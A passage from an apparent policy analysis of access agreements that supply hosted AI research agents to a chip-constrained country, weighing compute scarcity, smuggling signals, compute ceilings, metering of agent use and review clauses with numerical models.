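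Smuggled hardware is also hard to take back. The United States can, at least in principle, stop a foreign data center from renting chips to a recipient, but it can't switch off chips already inside China. If two recipients have the same K, the one that rents most of its chips would therefore be easier to slow down later. An estimate of how long scarcity will last should count owned and rented chips separately.

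### The case that the gap will widen

The leading developers are also adding chips, and they have much more money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. If the leader's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's computing capacity recently did, and the recipient's doubles each year, a gap of 10 to 1 becomes 29 to 1 after four years.

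How a widening gap in chips affects research depends on labor. At a σ of 0.71, if both sides use agents that multiply labor by ten and have a B of 2.3, the leader starts with 5.5 times the recipient's research output. If labor stays at that level, the lead shrinks to 4.3 times after four years, even though the gap in chips has almost tripled, because the leader no longer has enough labor to use all of its new chips well. If agents instead raise labor on both sides to a thousand times the original amount, the lead grows to 16 times. Agents are improving quickly, so a widening lead is more plausible.

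Another argument is that the shortage doesn't need to last long. Rhodium Group describes the view, which it associates with Anthropic, that the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute. On this view, AI systems may soon build their own successors without human help, and the first developer to reach that point might gain a decisive lead. A shortage lasting only months could therefore be enough if it covers that period. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others reply that such systems would be one more step in the normal development of AI, and that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner.

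A wider compute gap would protect the leader's lead, but it would not keep the recipient below a fixed level of capability. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario with weak Chinese production, the US lead grows from 12 times to 17 times, yet China's compute still rises almost sixfold. If an agreement is meant to stop a recipient from building a model that can help design weapons, that increase matters however much compute the leader has. For that purpose, it would be unwise to rely on today's shortage for more than about two years without rechecking it.

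### Signs that the safeguard is failing

A negotiator could watch for several signs that the recipient has more compute than expected:

- **Trade records that don't match.** China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there, according to Nanos and colleagues. Some of this is ordinary, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. But servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contain AI chips. If the November rule works, these shipments should shrink in 2027. If they reappear through another country, the smugglers have only changed routes.
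- **Orders that are too large for the buyer.** A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of power. Grunewald notes that all of Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred.
- **Chips that inspectors can't find.** The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed were a warning even if Nvidia located them later.
- **Less rationing.** DeepSeek limited its free users in November to save compute. If it lifts those limits without a more efficient model, or if the price of renting an H100 in China falls toward the price elsewhere, chips have probably become easier to get.
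- **Higher domestic output.** Huawei would be ahead of the forecast if it made many more than 1.5 million chips a year or found a reliable supply of high-bandwidth memory.
- **Larger experiments.** Hosted agents write the code that starts a recipient's experiments, so the provider may be able to see how many chips each one requests. A move from hundreds of chips to thousands would be hard to explain if the recipient's K had stayed the same.

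The size of experiments is probably the earliest of these signs, but a recipient could hide new chips by having its own staff launch the largest runs. Trade records are harder for the recipient to control, but they arrive late and cover a whole country. Checking either sign only once a year would be too slow, since the example recipient's research output with agents rises by 74% in the first year.

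## Writing compute limits into an access agreement

A provider can watch for signs that a recipient is acquiring chips, or it can ask the recipient to promise not to acquire them. A written limit makes acquiring extra chips a breach of the agreement, which gives the provider clear grounds to act. The recipient will want something in return for the limit and the inspections that come with it.

### What the proposals would exchange

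*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes how countries with leading AI developers could share resources such as chips and data, access to finished models, or part of the profits with other countries. They could make these benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement, much as the US "Atoms for Peace" program tied civilian nuclear technology to limits on weapons. A country that trusted the offer might gain more by cutting back its own AI program than by continuing a race it would probably lose. But in some models of AI races, sharing technology can backfire because a country that is catching up has more reason to race.

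*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible international body that would give states legitimate access to powerful AI, but calls this role speculative.

Other proposals focus on restraint. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a much more detailed draft. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. In return, members can keep buying and using AI chips, which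 the agreement denies to countries that stay out.

Neither Dennis and colleagues nor Scher and colleagues say what to do about hosted agents that speed up a recipient's own AI research. Dennis and colleagues point out that chips are of little use to a country without the people to use them, but they don't consider that a hosted model could do those people's work. Scher and colleagues write that once AI can substantially automate AI development, an agreement must control inference as well as training. They left inference controls out of their draft agreement because these would be more invasive, and because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem capable enough to need them. The second reason is out of date now that AI companies leave most of their coding to models. The draft also forbids members to help with prohibited research by "providing controlled tools or chips". Research agents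 could count as controlled tools, but it doesn't mention them.

Some domestic proposals address the issue. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a legal "speed limit" on AI building its successors, and Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

### Relying on scarcity alone

The simplest agreement offers access to the models and includes no terms on chips, because the recipient has so few. Nobody has to negotiate a limit or admit inspectors.

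This approach assumes that σ is well below 1 and that agents do little to improve experiments. Even at a σ of 0.5, agents that supply ten times the labor and have a B of 2.3 give the example recipient an uplift of 2.5. The recipient makes no promise that the provider must verify, but the provider still has to estimate how many chips the recipient has from trade records and other outside signs. If the estimate doubles, the recipient hasn't broken any rule, so the provider has to accept the change or withdraw access without the grounds that a breach would give it.

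The recipient may not see the offer as generous. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading countries could restrict a technology and then offer to ease the restriction in exchange for concessions. A country under export controls could easily see an offer of hosted agents in the same way, as a substitute for chips it would otherwise have bought.

### A declared ceiling

A ceiling makes access conditional on the recipient keeping its compute below a stated amount. Suppose the example recipient has 10,000 H100-equivalents for research and agrees not to exceed that. With a B of 2.3, even unlimited agent labor can't raise its research pace above 2.5 times the original if σ is 0.5, or 5.3 times if σ is 0.71. If σ is 1 or more, the ceiling sets no such limit. Better agents also weaken the ceiling. If B doubles, the ceiling has to fall by half to have the same effect.

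The ceiling has to cover the total compute used for research, because limits on single training runs would miss most experiments. A TasteVal run takes 40 H100-hours, or roughly 10^20 operations, which is a hundredth of the amount that needs approval in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The recipient could complete 6,000 such runs a day without any of them exceeding that threshold. The draft counts a large search over training settings as one run, so it would cover some of these runs. It also bans research into better training methods, but an agreement that allowed research agents would not include that ban.

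The draft's rules for counting chips are more useful here. Members register their clusters within 120 days, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update the register every 90 days. They give 14 days' notice before moving chips. However, Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers with about 10,000 H100s or more, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden site slightly too small to find could therefore almost double the example recipient's compute.

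Inspectors also need to know how many researchers share the chips and how much of the chips' time goes to research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think companies can fairly easily track their research headcount and compute allocation. They suggest that governments collect the compute figures confidentially. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its compute allocation from inside the company. A recipient could reasonably ask its provider to accept the same checks.

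The parties also have to decide whether the ceiling is a fixed number of chips or a share of the leader's compute. Josh You reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If its chip count grows as fast, a recipient held to 10,000 chips will fall from 1% of Anthropic's compute to 0.06% in two years. A ceiling set at 1% would rise to 160,000 chips, far too many to restrain the recipient's research.

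A recipient may well regard a fixed compute limit as permanent second-class status. Dennis and colleagues compare such restrictions to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose unequal treatment of states has become more contentious over time.

### Metering agents by compute

The provider could reduce the recipient's agent use as its compute grows, instead of limiting chips. Suppose the provider wants to hold the recipient's research at the pace it reaches with 10,000 chips, ten times its own staff's labor and a B of 2.3. The table shows how much labor the recipient could have, as a multiple of its own staff's labor.

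| σ | 10,000 chips | 20,000 chips | 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | no agents | no agents |
| 0.71 | 10 times | 1.6 times | no agents |
| 1 | 10 times | 5 times | 2.5 times |

"No agents" means that better experiments alone would take the recipient past the limit, even if the agents added no labor. With 40,000 chips and a σ of 0.5, the recipient would exceed the limit without any agents.

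Metering therefore works best if σ is near 1 or higher, because reducing labor then slows research a lot, while a ceiling works best if σ is low. Since σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, a provider would be unwise to rely on either alone.

Metering requires the provider to verify the recipient's chips and decide which agent use counts as AI research. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) raises the second problem for proposals to ban self-improving AI, asking whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, or having an agent run experiments and pick the best results. A provider metering use would have to answer the same questions. Like any limit on tokens or the number of agents, metering also becomes less effective as models improve, because the same allowance produces more research.

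This design gives the recipient a reason to hide chips, because it loses some of its agents for every chip it declares. It might keep new chips abroad or disguise research as ordinary software work. But metering doesn't forbid the recipient from building its own AI industry. A government that cares about technological independence may find that easier to accept than a ceiling, though it may dislike having a foreign company sort through its researchers' requests.

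### The recipient's reason to end the scarcity

A deal that depends on a shortage of chips gives the recipient a reason to end the shortage, especially because the agents make each additional chip 3.7 times as valuable to its research. This objection is strongest when the agreement relies on scarcity alone, because the recipient can then smuggle or build chips without risking the loss of the agents.

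A recipient that exceeds a compute ceiling could lose the agents. Suppose it secretly adds 10,000 chips, doubling its compute, and σ is 0.71. If nobody notices, its research runs at 5.6 times its pace before the agreement, instead of 3.2 times. If the provider finds the chips and withdraws the agents, the pace falls to 1.6 times. On average, cheating speeds up research unless the chance of being caught is above about 60%. This threshold rises to 79% if σ is 0.5, because chips are then worth more relative to agents, and falls to 37% if σ is 1.

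Those thresholds would be lower if the recipient also stood to lose models that its hospitals and businesses relied on. That is a reason to put all kinds of access in the same agreement, but such reliance is also the dependence that Dennis and colleagues worry about. A recipient that doubts the provider will keep its word has another reason to build up its own supply of chips.

The recipient could also leave the agreement openly. At a σ of 0.71, a recipient with 10,000 chips would need about 64,000 to do as much research without the agents as it does with them. If it could double its chips every year outside the agreement, it would have that many in 2.7 years. If open models already multiply its labor by five, it would need only 28,000 chips, which would take about 18 months. The provider can keep the agreement attractive for longer by supplying better agents, but these also speed up the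 research that the agreement is meant to restrain.

### Offering chips as a benefit

Dennis and colleagues list compute among the resources that countries could share, and Scher and colleagues make the right to buy chips a reward for joining. If an agreement also supplies research agents, offering chips removes the safeguard that limited compute provides. Another 10,000 chips would raise the pace of the example recipient's research from 3.2 times to 5.6 times what it was before the agreement.

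The provider could keep the chips in its own data centers and rent them out for approved uses. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies classify customers' workloads, and note that a host can adjust or withdraw hosted compute. Scher and colleagues point out that slow connections between chips allow inference but prevent large training runs. Slow connections wouldn't limit experiments that run on a single chip, however.

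Even if the provider blocks every experiment on the rented chips, the recipient can move its hospitals' software onto them and use its own chips for research. It would therefore be safer to offer finished applications instead of renting out chips, and to count any of the recipient's own chips that those applications free up toward its compute ceiling.

Offering some chips could still make sense. A recipient might refuse any agreement without them, and the provider can switch off rented chips in its own data center but not smuggled ones. If the provider offered 5,000 rented chips in exchange for a lower limit on how many chips the recipient owns, it could end up with more control than before.

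### The case for limiting research compute

Tadepalli concludes that his analysis of Anthropic's acceleration "favors AI regulations that restrict R&D compute". Chips are easier to count than ideas, and if extra chips produced much of the speedup, a government could slow research by limiting them without restricting the models that everyone else uses.

But the conclusion relies on Greenblatt's formula, which also implies that the limits would have to be severe. Under it, halving a developer's research compute slows its research by only 27%. If agents had made the developer's researchers ten times as productive, a government would have to cut the developer's research compute to 6% of the original amount to restore the old pace.

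A σ below 1 makes compute limits more powerful, but a limit strict enough to cancel the agents' contribution would still be severe. At a σ of 0.71, the example recipient would have to cut its chips from 10,000 to about 2,500 to cancel the effect of ten times the labor and a B of 2.3. Few recipients would sign such an agreement. Tadepalli's conclusion is therefore a stronger argument for stopping a recipient from adding chips than for trying to cancel what the agents already contribute.

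Research compute is also hard to separate from other compute, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments at night. A limit on total compute is easier to check, but it restricts the hospitals and businesses the access is supposed to help.

### A review clause

Because none of these numbers will stay accurate for long, the agreement should state when the parties must reconsider it. Suppose they agree to a review if the estimated uplift passes 3.5. The example recipient starts with 10,000 chips, which is a K of 0.1, and an uplift of 3.2. With σ at 0.71, the compute level that triggers the review follows in three steps:

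1. Raise the limit to the power 0.4, which gives 3.5^0.4 = 1.651.
2. Write x for K^−0.4. Without agents, the labor and compute terms add up to 1 + x. With them, they add up to 0.398 + 0.717x. The uplift is 3.5 when the first sum is 1.651 times the second, so x is 1.87.
3. Convert back to compute. K is 1.87^−2.5, or 0.21, which is 21,000 chips.

A recipient that doubled its chips every year would reach this level after about 13 months. But the result is very sensitive to σ and B, as the table shows. The last column uses a different limit, which triggers a review when the recipient's research exceeds four times its pre-agreement pace, whether the increase comes from agents or new chips.

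| σ | B | Uplift at the start | Chips at which uplift passes 3.5 | Chips at which pace passes 4 times the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 80,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.71 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 46,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.71 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 21,000 | 13,000 |
| 0.71 | 2.6 | 3.6 | already passed | 12,000 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.8 | already passed | already passed |

The uplift rises slowly as the recipient adds chips, so a small error in B moves the trigger by tens of thousands of chips. The recipient's total pace rises much faster with compute, so the second limit, which is based on that pace, is far less sensitive to such errors. That makes it the better limit to write into an agreement, though the recipient can fairly object that it counts the effect of chips it would have bought anyway.

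The parties should also settle in advance what happens when the recipient passes the limit. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change expires after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. A recipient with a similar veto would have no reason to approve a cut in its own access, so a formula that requires no vote would work better. For example, at a σ of 0.71, if the recipient reached 20,000 chips, the provider would cut the recipient's labor from ten times the original amount to about three times to bring its research back to the limit.

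The provider should repeat the calculation before it gives the recipient each new model, not only when the recipient gets new chips. If B rises from 2.3 to 3.0, the recipient passes four times its original pace on the 10,000 chips it already has. At TasteVal's recent rate of one doubling every three months, that rise would take about five weeks.
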